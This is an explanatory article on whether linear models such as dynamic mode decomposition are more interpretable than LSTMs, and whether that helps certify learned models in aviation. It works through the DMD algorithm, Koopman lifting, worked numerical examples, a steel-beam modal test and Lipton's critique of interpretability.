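# Are linear models such as dynamic mode decomposition more interpretable than recurrent neural networks, and does that help to certify learned systems?

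## What is being compared, and what is certification?

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) and recurrent neural networks (RNNs) are two ways of learning from measurements how a system changes over time and predicting what it will do next. DMD, which the fluid dynamicist Peter Schmid published in 2010, fits a linear rule to the measurements and splits that rule into patterns that each oscillate, grow or decay at a single rate. An RNN is a neural network that processes the measurements one at a time and carries a list of internal numbers from each step to the next. Many researchers regard linear models as more interpretable, meaning that a person can see from the model itself how it produces its outputs. Some hope this interpretability will make learned models easier to approve for use in aircraft, power plants and other settings where an error can kill people.

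### From measurements to a prediction

One example task is predicting the loads on an aircraft during ditching, an emergency landing on water. Schwarz, Überrück and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning based Prediction of Ditching Loads*, simulated such landings for an aircraft about the size of an Airbus A320. They recorded the pressure load at 16,384 points on the fuselage every 0.1 seconds after impact, and trained models to predict the next set of loads from the last three.

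For these models, the state of the system is the list of 16,384 loads at one moment. A fuller description would include the speed and pitch of the aircraft, but the models receive only the loads. One measurement of the state is a snapshot, and a sequence of snapshots is a time series. The model is a rule that turns recent snapshots into the next one. It can also run on its own output. It computes snapshot 4 from snapshots 1, 2 and 3, then snapshot 5 from 2, 3 and the predicted 4, and so on until the loads have died away. An early error therefore affects every later prediction.

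Such a model is a surrogate model, a fast stand-in for a slower, more detailed simulation. DMD and an RNN differ in the form of the rule that takes one snapshot to the next.

### Linear rules and eigenvalues

A rule is linear if effects add up and scale. Doubling every load in the current snapshot doubles every load in the prediction, and the prediction for the sum of two snapshots is the sum of the two separate predictions. Every linear rule from one snapshot to the next has the form

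xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ

where xₜ is the snapshot at time t and A is a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each entry of the table has a definite meaning. The entry in row 5, column 9 is the amount that one unit of load at point 9 now contributes to the load at point 5 a tenth of a second later. For the fuselage, though, the full table has about 268 million entries, which nobody can read. Linearity alone does not make a model readable.

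The help comes from special patterns on which the whole matrix acts like a single number:

A v = λ v

The pattern v is a mode and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A snapshot with the shape v keeps that shape at the next step, multiplied by λ. With λ = 0.9, the pattern loses a tenth of its strength at each step, and about 35% remains after ten steps. With λ = 1.1, it grows to about 2.6 times its original strength after ten steps. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, whose size gives growth or decay and whose angle gives the frequency of an oscillation. For example, an angle of 36 degrees per step, with 0.1 seconds between snapshots, means one full cycle per second.

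Diepeveen, Schwenk and Bertozzi write out the oscillating case in full in *Latent Diffeomorphic Dynamic Mode Decomposition*. After a change of coordinates, the matrix splits into small blocks, each of which acts on only two numbers. Each block rotates its pair by the angle ωΔt and multiplies it by e^(−μΔt), where Δt is the time between snapshots, so the frequency ω and decay rate μ fully describe what the block does. Because the rule is linear, the blocks do not affect one another, and a person can study each one separately and add up the results.

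### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

An RNN has a hidden state, a list of numbers h that it updates at every step. In slightly simplified notation, the general form that Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, give is

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),  yₜ = G(hₜ)

where xₜ is the input and yₜ the output, such as the predicted loads. The functions F and G contain weights, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the recorded data. F is usually nonlinear, so effects no longer add up, and the response to two loads together may differ from the sum of the responses to each.

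Simple RNNs are hard to train on long sequences, because the correction that training sends back through the steps tends to shrink to nothing or to blow up. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997 to deal with this. An LSTM keeps a second list, the cell state c, and controls it with gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)
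- input gate: iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)
- candidate: gₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)
- new cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- new hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The matrices W and U and the lists b hold the weights. The function σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose one cell holds the value 2, with its forget gate at 0.9, input gate at 0.1 and candidate at −1. The new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. If the output gate is at 0.5, the cell passes on 0.5 × tanh(1.7), or about 0.47.

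Each of these steps is simple arithmetic open to inspection, but it is hard to say what any of the numbers stands for. The most accurate of the ditching models compresses each snapshot to ten numbers and passes them through two LSTM layers of 100 cells each, which together hold 124,800 weights. The effect of the weight that connects the output of cell 7 to the forget gate of cell 12, for example, depends on how active cell 7 is, how close the gate is to 0 or 1, what cell 12 contains, and whether the output gate lets any of it through. All of these change from step to step, so no single description of what the weight does is true at every step.

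The labels are arbitrary as well. Swapping cells 7 and 12, along with all their connections, leaves every prediction the same. Reversing the sign of a cell's content also leaves predictions the same, if the weights into its candidate and out of the cell change sign too. Two networks with different weights can therefore be the same model. Eigenvalues, however, stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Bonassi and colleagues also write that the entries of the hidden state, which nobody measures, "generally have no physical meaning at all".

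### Interpretability, explainability, verification and certification

*Machine Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (Brunton, Noack and Koumoutsakos, 2019) defines interpretability as the degree to which an expert human can understand or interpret a model. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.9 is an interpretable part of a model because an engineer can conclude from it that a load pattern will fade by a tenth at each step.

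Explainability is the ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how a system produces its results. People can get this information without reading the model directly. For example, a separate program could mark the fuselage points that most influenced an LSTM's latest prediction. An engineer could find that useful even though the LSTM's 124,800 weights would be no easier to read.

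Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes the standard example in aviation, a neural network for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Researchers used automated solvers to prove exact safety properties of this network, but the paper also stresses that such proofs become intractable for large networks. Nobody had to understand the network's weights for the proof to hold, and a person can understand a model well without having a proof about it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) likewise treats verification and explainability under separate headings.

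Certification is a competent authority's formal finding that a product meets its safety requirements. For example, the European and American rules for large aircraft include provisions on ditching, which aim to prevent immediate injuries and limit damage so that the aircraft floats long enough for the occupants to get out. An authority that certifies an aircraft has found, among many other things, that it meets these provisions. Proofs, tests and explanations can serve as evidence for such a finding, but they are not themselves certification.

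### A model in the aircraft or a model in the design office

A learned model can enter certification in two ways, the first of which is as part of the product. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) lists flight control, taxiing, camera-based landing and advice to pilots among the possible uses of neural networks on board, and notes that the applicable standards predate the wide use of machine learning. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) write that certification processes such as DO-178, a standard for aircraft software, cannot be applied to neural networks because their behaviour depends at least as much on trained parameters as on code, and these parameters are "not directly mathematically understandable".

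*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) traces the shortcomings of the existing standards to the shift from development that starts with requirements to development that starts with data. Both a DMD matrix and an LSTM are fitted to data, so those shortcomings apply to the DMD model too, even though it is linear.

The other way is as an engineering tool whose results support the approval of something else. The ditching models are tools of this kind. *Conditional Neural Field based Reduced Order Model for Dynamic Ditching Load Prediction* (Schwarz, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a commercial aircraft needs a ditching analysis for its certification, and that this analysis can use simulations. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case from work with Airbus, in which a network takes 26 inputs,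 such as the loads on one region of the fuselage, and predicts how close that region is to each of six kinds of structural failure.

How a readable model could help depends on whether it is used in design or on board the aircraft. In the design office, engineers have time to check a doubtful prediction against a slower simulation or a physical test, and the authority's finding concerns the aircraft. A model on board has to work on inputs that nobody has checked beforehand, often within a fraction of a second, and the finding has to cover the model as well. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) appears to make a similar distinction, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists rulemaking on AI trustworthiness and work on trustworthy AI tools as separate items.

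### The argument in three claims

The case for linear models in certification rests on three claims, and each depends on the one before it.

1. A linear model splits into explicit parts, namely modes and their eigenvalues.
2. People can understand the system through those parts.
3. That understanding helps an authority to approve the model.

Diepeveen and colleagues openly make the claims about explicit parts and human understanding. They call DMD an interpretable method, write that LSTMs "often lack interpretability", and propose a hybrid in which a linear rule carries the memory. In a test on artificial river data with a built-in frequency of 0.0099, their model recovered a frequency of 0.0097, so a person could have learned the system's approximate frequency by reading it off the model. For a real river, they had no known frequency to compare with. Schwarz and colleagues are more cautious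 in their 2024 ditching study, writing that Koopman methods "may provide better access to interpretability than LSTM". These methods describe the state by additional functions of it so that a linear rule fits better. The term "interpretable" also appears in biology, in *An Interpretable Data-Driven Model of the Flight Dynamics of Hawks* (2026), which draws on the DMD literature.

A result from the ditching study itself counts against the claim about explicit parts. The more accurate version of its Koopman model passes every prediction through nonlinear networks before the next step, so its dynamics are no longer linear. A different objection applies to the claim about understanding: nonlinear models can have readable parts too. Bonassi and colleagues describe a type of RNN whose state is a list of past inputs and outputs. In *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic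 Autoencoders*, Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025) train networks whose internal variables an engineer can examine one at a time.

The claim about approval is much harder to attribute to anyone. Brunton, Kutz and colleagues (2020) come closest in *Data-Driven Aerospace Engineering*, a review by researchers from the University of Washington and Boeing. They write that data-driven models in aerospace "must be certifiable and verifiable", must generalise beyond their training data, and must be interpretable and explainable by humans. But they don't argue that meeting one of these requirements helps to meet another, and they discuss DMD elsewhere in the review, among the methods for finding patterns in data. Similarly, in the introduction to their 2025 paper, Schwarz and colleagues call ditching analysis critical for certification and, a few sentences later, call interpretability critical "in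 an industrial process", but they don't explicitly connect the two.

Other authors, including Gariel and colleagues, instead treat opacity as an obstacle. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) contrasts the structured intermediate steps of traditional models with the unstructured ones in a neural network, which often number in the millions. This gives the claim about approval some support, but less than it may seem. If opacity is one obstacle among several, removing it does not show that the others are gone.

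The opposing view is that an authority can approve a model on statistical evidence about its behaviour, without anyone examining how it works internally. Lacasa and colleagues and *Bounding the Black Box* both take this approach to certification. Even the Washington and Boeing researchers, in their review, expect that statistical approaches, or others not yet identified, will become necessary.

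## How does dynamic mode decomposition break a system's behaviour into parts?

Peter Schmid and Joern Sesterhenn presented DMD at a physics meeting in 2008, two years before Schmid's paper on it appeared. The method came from fluid mechanics, where a simulation or a camera can record a flow at hundreds of thousands of points. DMD let researchers extract the main moving patterns from such recordings without first building a model of the flow. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (Colbrook, 2023), a review of the many versions that followed, lists uses in neuroscience, disease modelling, robotics, power grids and finance.

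### The algorithm

DMD finds the matrix A that maps each snapshot to the next with the smallest total squared error over all the recorded steps. *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2013) uses this least-squares definition for exact DMD, now the standard version. Exact DMD needs only pairs of snapshots a fixed time apart, so engineers can pool data from several test runs.

For a large system, A is too big to compute. Dias, Surasinghe and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of tidal flows through the Strait of Gibraltar*, applied DMD to six days of simulated ocean currents. They had 144 hourly snapshots of 2,334,720 numbers each, so A would have had about 5.5 trillion entries. Exact DMD finds the eigenvalues and modes without ever writing A down:

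1. Place all the snapshots except the last side by side as the columns of a table X, and all except the first as the columns of a table Y. Each column of Y is then one step later than the same column of X.
2. Compute a truncated singular value decomposition, X ≈ UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are r fixed patterns whose weighted sums reproduce the snapshots as closely as any r patterns can. Σ holds the overall strength of each pattern, and V holds the way its weight varies from snapshot to snapshot.
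3. Form the reduced matrix Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹. It has only r rows and r columns, and it turns the weights of the r patterns at one step into their weights at the next.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λᵣ of Ã and the eigenvectors w₁, …, wᵣ that go with them.
5. Turn each eigenvector back into a full-size pattern, the mode vⱼ = YVΣ⁻¹wⱼ.
6. Find the amplitudes b₁, …, bᵣ, which are the weights that make the modes add up to the first snapshot, x₀.

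The forecast for n steps later is then a sum with one term for each mode:

xₙ ≈ b₁λ₁ⁿv₁ + b₂λ₂ⁿv₂ + … + bᵣλᵣⁿvᵣ

The modes and amplitudes stay fixed, and only the powers of the eigenvalues change with time. This isn't true of the patterns in U, because each may mix several frequencies. Step 4 finds combinations of these patterns that each have a single frequency.

Whoever applies the method has to choose r, the number of patterns to keep. Too few leave out part of the behaviour, and too many let in noise. Colbrook writes that people often choose r by rules of thumb. Dias and colleagues kept 140 patterns, which gave a reduced matrix of 19,600 entries, and saw no noticeable difference when they tried other values between 80 and 143.

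Most of the computing effort goes into step 2. *Explainable forecasting from big weather data* (Salvador-Jasin, 2025) describes a 728-gigabyte temperature record covering 20 years at a single pressure level. Given the singular value decomposition of such a record, a laptop can fit a noise-resistant version of DMD in seconds.

### An example by hand

Suppose two sensors on a vibrating structure give the snapshots (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.48, 0.64). The two tables are

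X = [[1, 0.8], [0, 0.4]],  Y = [[0.8, 0.48], [0.4, 0.64]]

where each inner bracket is a row. With only two measured quantities there is nothing to truncate, and A follows directly. It has to carry (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4), so its first column is (0.8, 0.4). It also has to carry (0.8, 0.4) to (0.48, 0.64), which makes its second column (−0.4, 0.8):

A = [[0.8, −0.4], [0.4, 0.8]]

The eigenvalues solve λ² − 1.6λ + 0.8 = 0, which gives λ = 0.8 ± 0.4i, where i is the square root of −1. Their size is √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.894, and their angle is about 26.6 degrees. A full cycle of 360 degrees therefore takes about 13.6 steps. The strength of the motion falls by about 10.6% at each step and halves in about 6.2 steps.

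The modes are (1, −i) and (1, i), each with amplitude ½. When the forecast formula adds the two terms, the imaginary parts cancel and leave

xₙ = 0.894ⁿ × (cos 26.6°n, sin 26.6°n)

For n = 3 this gives (0.128, 0.704). Multiplying the last snapshot by A gives the same answer: 0.8 × 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.128 and 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.704.

If the snapshots are 0.1 seconds apart, an engineer can work out from these numbers that the structure swings once every 1.36 seconds and that the swing shrinks by half every 0.62 seconds. Because the size is below 1, the vibration dies out. It drops below 5% of its starting strength after 27 steps, or 2.7 seconds, which the engineer can calculate without running the model. The modes also show that the vibration is equally strong at both sensors, with the second a quarter of a cycle behind the first. The engineer cannot tell whether friction or air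 resistance makes the vibration fade, or whether a harder knock would follow the same rule.

In a large system with many sensors, the lags between them can be drawn as a map. One of the modes that Dias and colleagues found has a period of 24.34 hours, and its lag increases steadily along the African coast, which means the pattern travels. They estimated its speed at about 1 metre per second and compared this with the theoretical speed of a long wave on the boundary between the lighter Atlantic water and the denser Mediterranean water beneath it, √(g′h₁h₂/(h₁ + h₂)). With layers 100 and 200 metres thick and g′, the gravity that remains after allowing for buoyancy, at 0.015 m/s², the formula also gives 1 metre per second. The agreement is only approximate because the layer depths are round representative values, but DMD found the mode without using any wave theory.

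DMD does not rank its modes by importance. Ranking by amplitude favours patterns that start strong and vanish within hours, so Dias and colleagues ranked their modes by average strength over the six days. They then examined seven in detail, counting each pair like the one in the example as a single mode.

### The Koopman operator and lifting

Ocean currents follow nonlinear equations, and it may seem odd that a linear rule can describe them at all. The usual justification goes back to Bernard Koopman, who showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system becomes linear if one follows functions of the state instead of the state itself. The following system is a simple case:

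x → ax,  y → by + cx²

The arrow means "becomes, one step later". If a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the state (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 1), and (2, 0) becomes (1.8, 4). Doubling the starting state quadruples the second number, so no 2 × 2 matrix can give both results.

Now add a third coordinate, z = x². Since x becomes ax, z becomes a²x² = a²z, and the system turns into

x → ax,  y → by + cz,  z → a²z

This is exactly linear. Describing the state by additional functions in this way is called lifting. The matrix is [[a, 0, 0], [0, b, c], [0, 0, a²]], with eigenvalues a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and a² = 0.81. These are again easy to interpret. At each step, x shrinks by 10%, and y is the sum of a part that halves and a part, proportional to x², that shrinks by 19%.

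The Koopman operator extends this to every function of the state. If F is the rule that carries a state x to the next one, and g is any function that returns a number for each state, the operator K turns g into the function

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

Kg gives the value g will have one step later. K is linear whatever F is, because the next value of g + h is the next value of g plus the next value of h.

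The drawback is that the list of functions is usually infinite. Suppose x becomes 0.9x + 0.1x² at each step. Predicting the next x requires x². But x² becomes 0.81x² + 0.18x³ + 0.01x⁴, which requires x³ and x⁴, and these require still higher powers. A computer model has to cut the list off somewhere, so its linear rule is normally only an approximation.

Clarence Rowley and colleagues connected DMD with the Koopman operator in 2009. In these terms, ordinary DMD is the version that uses no functions beyond the measured quantities themselves. *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties* (2016) shows that DMD matrices converge to a finite representation of the operator for ergodic systems, in which one long run passes through all the typical states in their proper proportions.

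Ordinary DMD works best on a nonlinear system once its motion has settled into a repeating cycle. Colbrook demonstrates this with a simulated flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices at regular intervals. He applied DMD to 120 snapshots of the velocity at 160,000 points, with about 24 snapshots per cycle. The resulting eigenvalues are all powers of a single one, so their angles are multiples of about 15 degrees, like the overtones of a musical note. Baddoo, Herrmann and colleagues write that DMD typically gives accurate models only for motion that repeats or nearly repeats (*Kernel Learning for Robust Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, 2021).

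### Lifting with chosen functions: extended DMD

Extended DMD, which Matthew Williams and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds nonlinear functions of the measurements to every snapshot and then fits a matrix as before. The matrix, its eigenvalues and the list of functions are all explicit, but whether a person can make sense of them depends on which functions are chosen.

Dias and colleagues used a mild form of lifting, adding a function that anyone who understands currents can interpret. The function was the horizontal speed, √(Uₓ² + U_y²), which they added to the three components of the current's velocity so that they could read it directly from each mode.

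Colbrook gives a less readable example, a frictionless oscillator with two stable resting points. Its state is only two numbers, but he lifted it with up to 1,000 functions, each of which peaks at one point and fades with distance from it. With 1,000 functions, the matrix has a million entries. A typical entry is the influence of the 412th function on the 7th, which anyone can look up but which corresponds to nothing an engineer would recognise. Most of the eigenvalues were also false, because the list of functions was cut off.

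The list also grows quickly for large systems. Including every square and every product of two loads for the 16,384 loads on the ditching aircraft would add about 134 million functions. Kernel versions of extended DMD avoid this by computing with similarities between snapshots, but they don't write out the individual functions. According to Baddoo and colleagues, extended DMD still works poorly on systems with several resting points, because the lifted model is linear.

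### Lifting with learned functions: Koopman autoencoders

A Koopman autoencoder leaves the choice of functions to a neural network. An encoder E turns the snapshot into a list of hidden coordinates, a matrix K moves them forward, and a decoder D turns the result back into a snapshot:

z₀ = E(x₀),  zₙ = Kⁿz₀,  xₙ ≈ D(zₙ)

Training adjusts E, K and D together so that decoding an encoded snapshot returns the original and decoded forecasts match the later snapshots. K is usually small, so its eigenvalues are easy to compute, but the meaning of the hidden coordinates depends on the weights of E and D and is hard to work out from them. A mode of K is now a pattern across those coordinates. If D is nonlinear, doubling the mode's strength does not necessarily double any sensor measurement.

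The eigenvalues also become less informative. If a load x is always positive and shrinks by 10% at each step, an encoder that passes x on unchanged leads to the eigenvalue 0.9. An encoder that squares x leads to 0.81, and a decoder that takes the square root then gives exactly the same predictions. An engineer who read the second model's eigenvalue as the fading of the load would expect a loss of 19% per step, almost twice the true figure. A linear decoder prevents this particular error because it has to build x as a fixed weighted sum of the hidden coordinates, so 0.9 must be among the model's eigenvalues.

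The eigenvalues are even less informative in the more accurate Koopman model from the ditching study. That model's dynamics are not linear, so its eigenvalues do not describe how the loads develop over several steps.

*NeuralDMD* (SaraerToosi, Tu and colleagues, 2025) forecasts with a sum of modes, each with an explicit frequency and decay rate, and trains a neural network to produce the modes. The network takes a position on the map and returns the value of every mode there, which lets the method reconstruct wind fields over North America from about 500 measurements per hour. Although the network's weights are unreadable, the modes it produces can be plotted and are the same kind of object as modes from ordinary DMD. The method does not allow any mode to grow, so the absence of growing modes in its results is not a finding about the weather.

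### Separating inputs from the system's own behaviour

Aircraft and power plants also respond to pilots, controllers and motors. DMD with control, which Joshua Proctor, Steven Brunton and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, gives these inputs a matrix of their own:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

Here uₜ lists the inputs at time t, and B holds their effects. Suppose that a quantity halves at each step when left alone, but a motor adds 1 every time. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Ordinary DMD fits these steps with a single multiplier. The best fit is 1.27, which implies that the quantity grows by 27% per step without limit. If the fit includes the motor as an input, it recovers the correct values, A = 0.5 and B = 1.

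DMD with control adds nothing hidden to the model, and it makes the model easier to read because the matrix A then describes the system alone. But it can only separate out recorded inputs, so an unmeasured gust of wind still distorts A. Baddoo and colleagues explain this effect for disturbances in general.

### Making up for missing sensors with time delays

Often the sensors do not capture the whole state. Suppose that the second sensor in the worked example fails, leaving only the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.48, 0.128. A single number can grow, shrink or change sign from one step to the next, but no rule of the form xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ produces a cycle of 13.6 steps. Adding the previous measurement solves the problem:

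xₜ₊₁ = 1.6 xₜ − 0.8 xₜ₋₁

This rule correctly gives 1.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.48 and then 1.6 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. Written as a matrix acting on the pair (xₜ, xₜ₋₁), it has the same eigenvalues as before, 0.8 ± 0.4i. In this example, readings from one sensor, each paired with the previous reading, are enough to recover the frequency and decay of the complete system.

Time-delay DMD does this with many sensors and often hundreds of delays. The frequencies and decay rates stay explicit, but the modes become very long because each contains a copy of the pattern for every delay. These copies differ only by powers of the eigenvalue, so *Equation-Free Digital Twins for Nonlinear Structural Dynamics* (2026) keeps the first as the physical shape and discards the rest. The individual entries of the matrix are harder to interpret. The −0.8 in the rule above stands in for the failed sensor and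 does not represent a physical effect of the past on the present. A long list of delays can also produce far more eigenvalues than the system has real vibrations, so someone has to sort out which ones are real.

### Checking the modes of a steel beam

Si, Jayawardhana and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Modal Analysis for engineering structures via time-delay Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, combined delays and control inputs in a test on a steel strip 420 mm long, 30 mm high and 2 mm thick. They clamped the strip at one end, struck it with a hammer and recorded the vibration with three accelerometers, 8,192 times a second. They repeated the fit for every number of delays from 250 to 300 and averaged the results. For comparison, they analysed the same recording with pLSCF, the standard method in industry.

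The table lists each mode's frequency and damping ratio. The damping ratio is 0 for a vibration that never fades and 1 for a motion with just enough damping to return to rest without oscillating.

| Mode | Frequency, pLSCF (Hz) | Frequency, DMD (Hz) | Damping ratio, pLSCF | Damping ratio, DMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.23 | 11.13 | 0.0146 | 0.0108 |
| 2 | 69.97 | 70.05 | 0.0063 | 0.0042 |
| 3 | 196.86 | 197.16 | 0.0039 | 0.0023 |
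| 4 | 388.39 | 388.26 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 392.25 | 390.58 | 0.0072 | 0.0059 |
| 6 | 624.08 | 624.77 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |

The two methods find frequencies that agree to within 1%. Si and colleagues also show that the methods fit equivalent linear models, so it is unsurprising that they find similar frequencies in the same data.

Textbook physics provides a more independent check. *Vision-Based Structural Damage Identification in Vibrating Beams via Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Rizmi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the theory for a uniform beam clamped at one end. The beam's bending frequencies are proportional to the squares of the positive solutions of cos(s) cosh(s) = −1, the first five of which are 1.875, 4.694, 7.855, 10.996 and 14.137. The ratios between the frequencies are therefore the same for all such beams, whatever their material or length. Starting from the 11.13 Hz that DMD found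 for the first mode, the theory predicts that the next four are at 69.8, 195.3, 382.7 and 632.7 Hz. DMD found modes at 70.0, 197.2 and 624.8 Hz, all within 1.3% of the theory, and a close pair at 388.3 and 390.6 Hz. The theory accounts for only one of that pair, so the other must have a different origin, such as twisting or the mounting.

Si and colleagues also filmed a strip of the same dimensions and tracked 1,207 points along its edge. From the video, DMD gave first two frequencies of 8.6 and 54.4 Hz, over a fifth lower than with the accelerometers. Si and colleagues do not explain the difference. The ratio between the two frequencies is still close to the theoretical one, which is consistent with a change in how the strip was clamped.

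The damping ratios agree much less well than the frequencies, with differences of 4% to 41%. Damping depends on how far the size of an eigenvalue falls below 1, and at 8,192 snapshots a second that distance is tiny. For the first mode, DMD's damping ratio corresponds to an eigenvalue of size 0.99991 and the industry method's to 0.99987. The vibration would halve in 0.92 seconds according to DMD and in 0.67 seconds according to the industry method. The strip's true damping is unknown, so the experiment cannot show which estimate is closer. In a simulated six-storey building with known damping and added noise, DMD's average estimates were at most 7% off, compared with 34% for the industry method.

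## Does having explicit parts make a model understandable to people?

DMD produces modes, frequencies and decay rates that anyone can list, but having the list does not necessarily help people understand the system better. Researchers often judge interpretability by the form of the model alone. For example, Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*, use characteristics such as additivity, sparsity and linearity. In their review of the field, *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) write that scientists find it relatively easy to interpret what simpler models learn, though they add that this assumption has critics.

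The best-known critic, Zachary Lipton, argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the word "interpretable" covers several different properties, and that a claim about interpretability means little unless the person making it says which one they mean.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three ways in which a model can be transparent:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
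- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the fitting procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution.

A small DMD model is easy to simulate. The two-sensor example in the previous section has a matrix of four numbers, so one step takes four multiplications and two additions. An engineer can also use the eigenvalues to find the state after 27 steps directly, which requires only 0.894²⁷ and the sine and cosine of 27 × 26.6 degrees. An LSTM with two inputs and two cells has 40 weights, and each step takes 38 multiplications and ten evaluations of σ or tanh. Someone with a calculator could do that too, but they would generally have to compute the first 26 steps to reach step 27.

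Nobody can work through a DMD model with thousands of modes by hand, and the ditching LSTM is also too large. Suppose a DMD model of the ditching fuselage kept 2,000 modes. The load at each of the 16,384 points would be a sum of 2,000 terms, so one snapshot would take about 33 million multiplications. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than ten years without a break. One step through the LSTM's 124,800 weights would take the same person about two weeks, not counting the network that turns its ten numbers back into loads. Size matters more here than the type of model, and Lipton likewise writes that a linear model with enough inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

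DMD has a clearer advantage in decomposability. An engineer can interpret each mode of the small example, while the weights of an LSTM have no fixed meaning, even with only two cells. Researchers do have methods for finding out afterwards what a cell responds to.

A mode in a large model still has a frequency and a decay rate, but an engineer may learn little from these about what the system does. Suppose two modes contribute 10 × 0.9ⁿ and −9 × 0.8ⁿ to the load at one point. The load rises from 1 to almost 3 over the first five steps, because the negative part shrinks faster. An engineer who examined the modes separately would see both shrink at every step and expect the load to fade. *Visualization and Selection of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Components for Unsteady Flow* (2020) calls the usual practice of studying components individually insufficient, partly because it leaves their relevance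 to the whole system unclear.

Fukuma, Majima and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, accurate, and interpretable decoding of electrocorticographic signals using dynamic mode decomposition*, used recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain to tell which of three hand movements a patient was making. In one analysis they applied DMD with 300 components to half a second of data from each attempt, so the 120 attempts by one patient gave about 36,000 modes. This led to a related difficulty, because the modes of different attempts had different frequencies and were hard to compare. They therefore merged all the modes of an attempt into one value for each electrode and each pair of electrodes. With the electrode values alone, they identified the movement 81% of the time, compared with 71% for a standard measure of signal power. The merged values were easier to interpret but no longer showed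 the frequency of any individual mode.

Keeping fewer modes is not always an option. *Model Order Reduction in Neuroscience* (2020) notes that a few modes cannot adequately capture travelling waves in networks of neurons.

DMD is more algorithmically transparent than an LSTM at any size. The same snapshots and the same number of patterns always give the same matrix, and *Extracting spatial-temporal coherent patterns in large-scale neural recordings using dynamic mode decomposition* (2014) lists uniqueness among the method's general properties. An LSTM's training starts from random weights and can produce a different model each time. Koopman autoencoders lack DMD's advantage because they learn their lifting in the same way as an LSTM learns its weights.

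### The cost of engineered inputs

Lipton concludes that linear models "are not strictly more interpretable" than deep neural networks. He accepts that linear models have greater algorithmic transparency, but argues that they often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as neural networks, and that people may not understand those inputs.

His example comes from *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016), which used records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit to predict which of 128 diagnoses each patient had. The records held 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, arranged by hour. Many values were missing, and the gaps carried information because staff decide when to run a test.

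An LSTM can use a simple flag that marks each missing measurement, but a linear model can give each flag only one fixed effect. A missing heart rate might mean that one patient has gone for a walk and that another is having an emergency, but the linear model has to treat both gaps alike. To make up for this, Lipton and colleagues calculated 1,040 new inputs, including medians, slopes and the number of times a measurement switched between present and missing, each for the whole stay and for three shorter periods that could overlap.

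| Model | Inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | Hourly values and gap flags | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 1,040 engineered inputs | 0.847 |
| LSTM | Hourly values and gap flags | 0.873 |

The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct diagnosis above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A model that always ranks diagnoses by how common they are scores 0.713. The engineered inputs closed just under half the gap between the linear model and the LSTM.

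A doctor could still understand many of these inputs, such as the highest heart rate in the first 12 hours. The weights are harder to interpret. A brief spike in heart rate can change the maximum for the whole stay and for one or more of the shorter periods, so no single weight gives the spike's effect. There are also about 133,000 weights, one for each input-diagnosis pair. Such weights can be fragile. In Lipton's other example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include age and immune deficiency.

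In DMD, lifting plays the part of the engineered inputs. Colbrook's unreadable million-entry matrix for a simple oscillator is an extreme case.

### Frequency and damping as familiar quantities

The best reply to Lipton, at least for vibrating structures, is that engineers already use frequency and damping. Si and colleagues compared DMD with the standard industry method on a steel strip. Both methods give their results in these two quantities, so an engineer can apply existing knowledge to a DMD model straight away.

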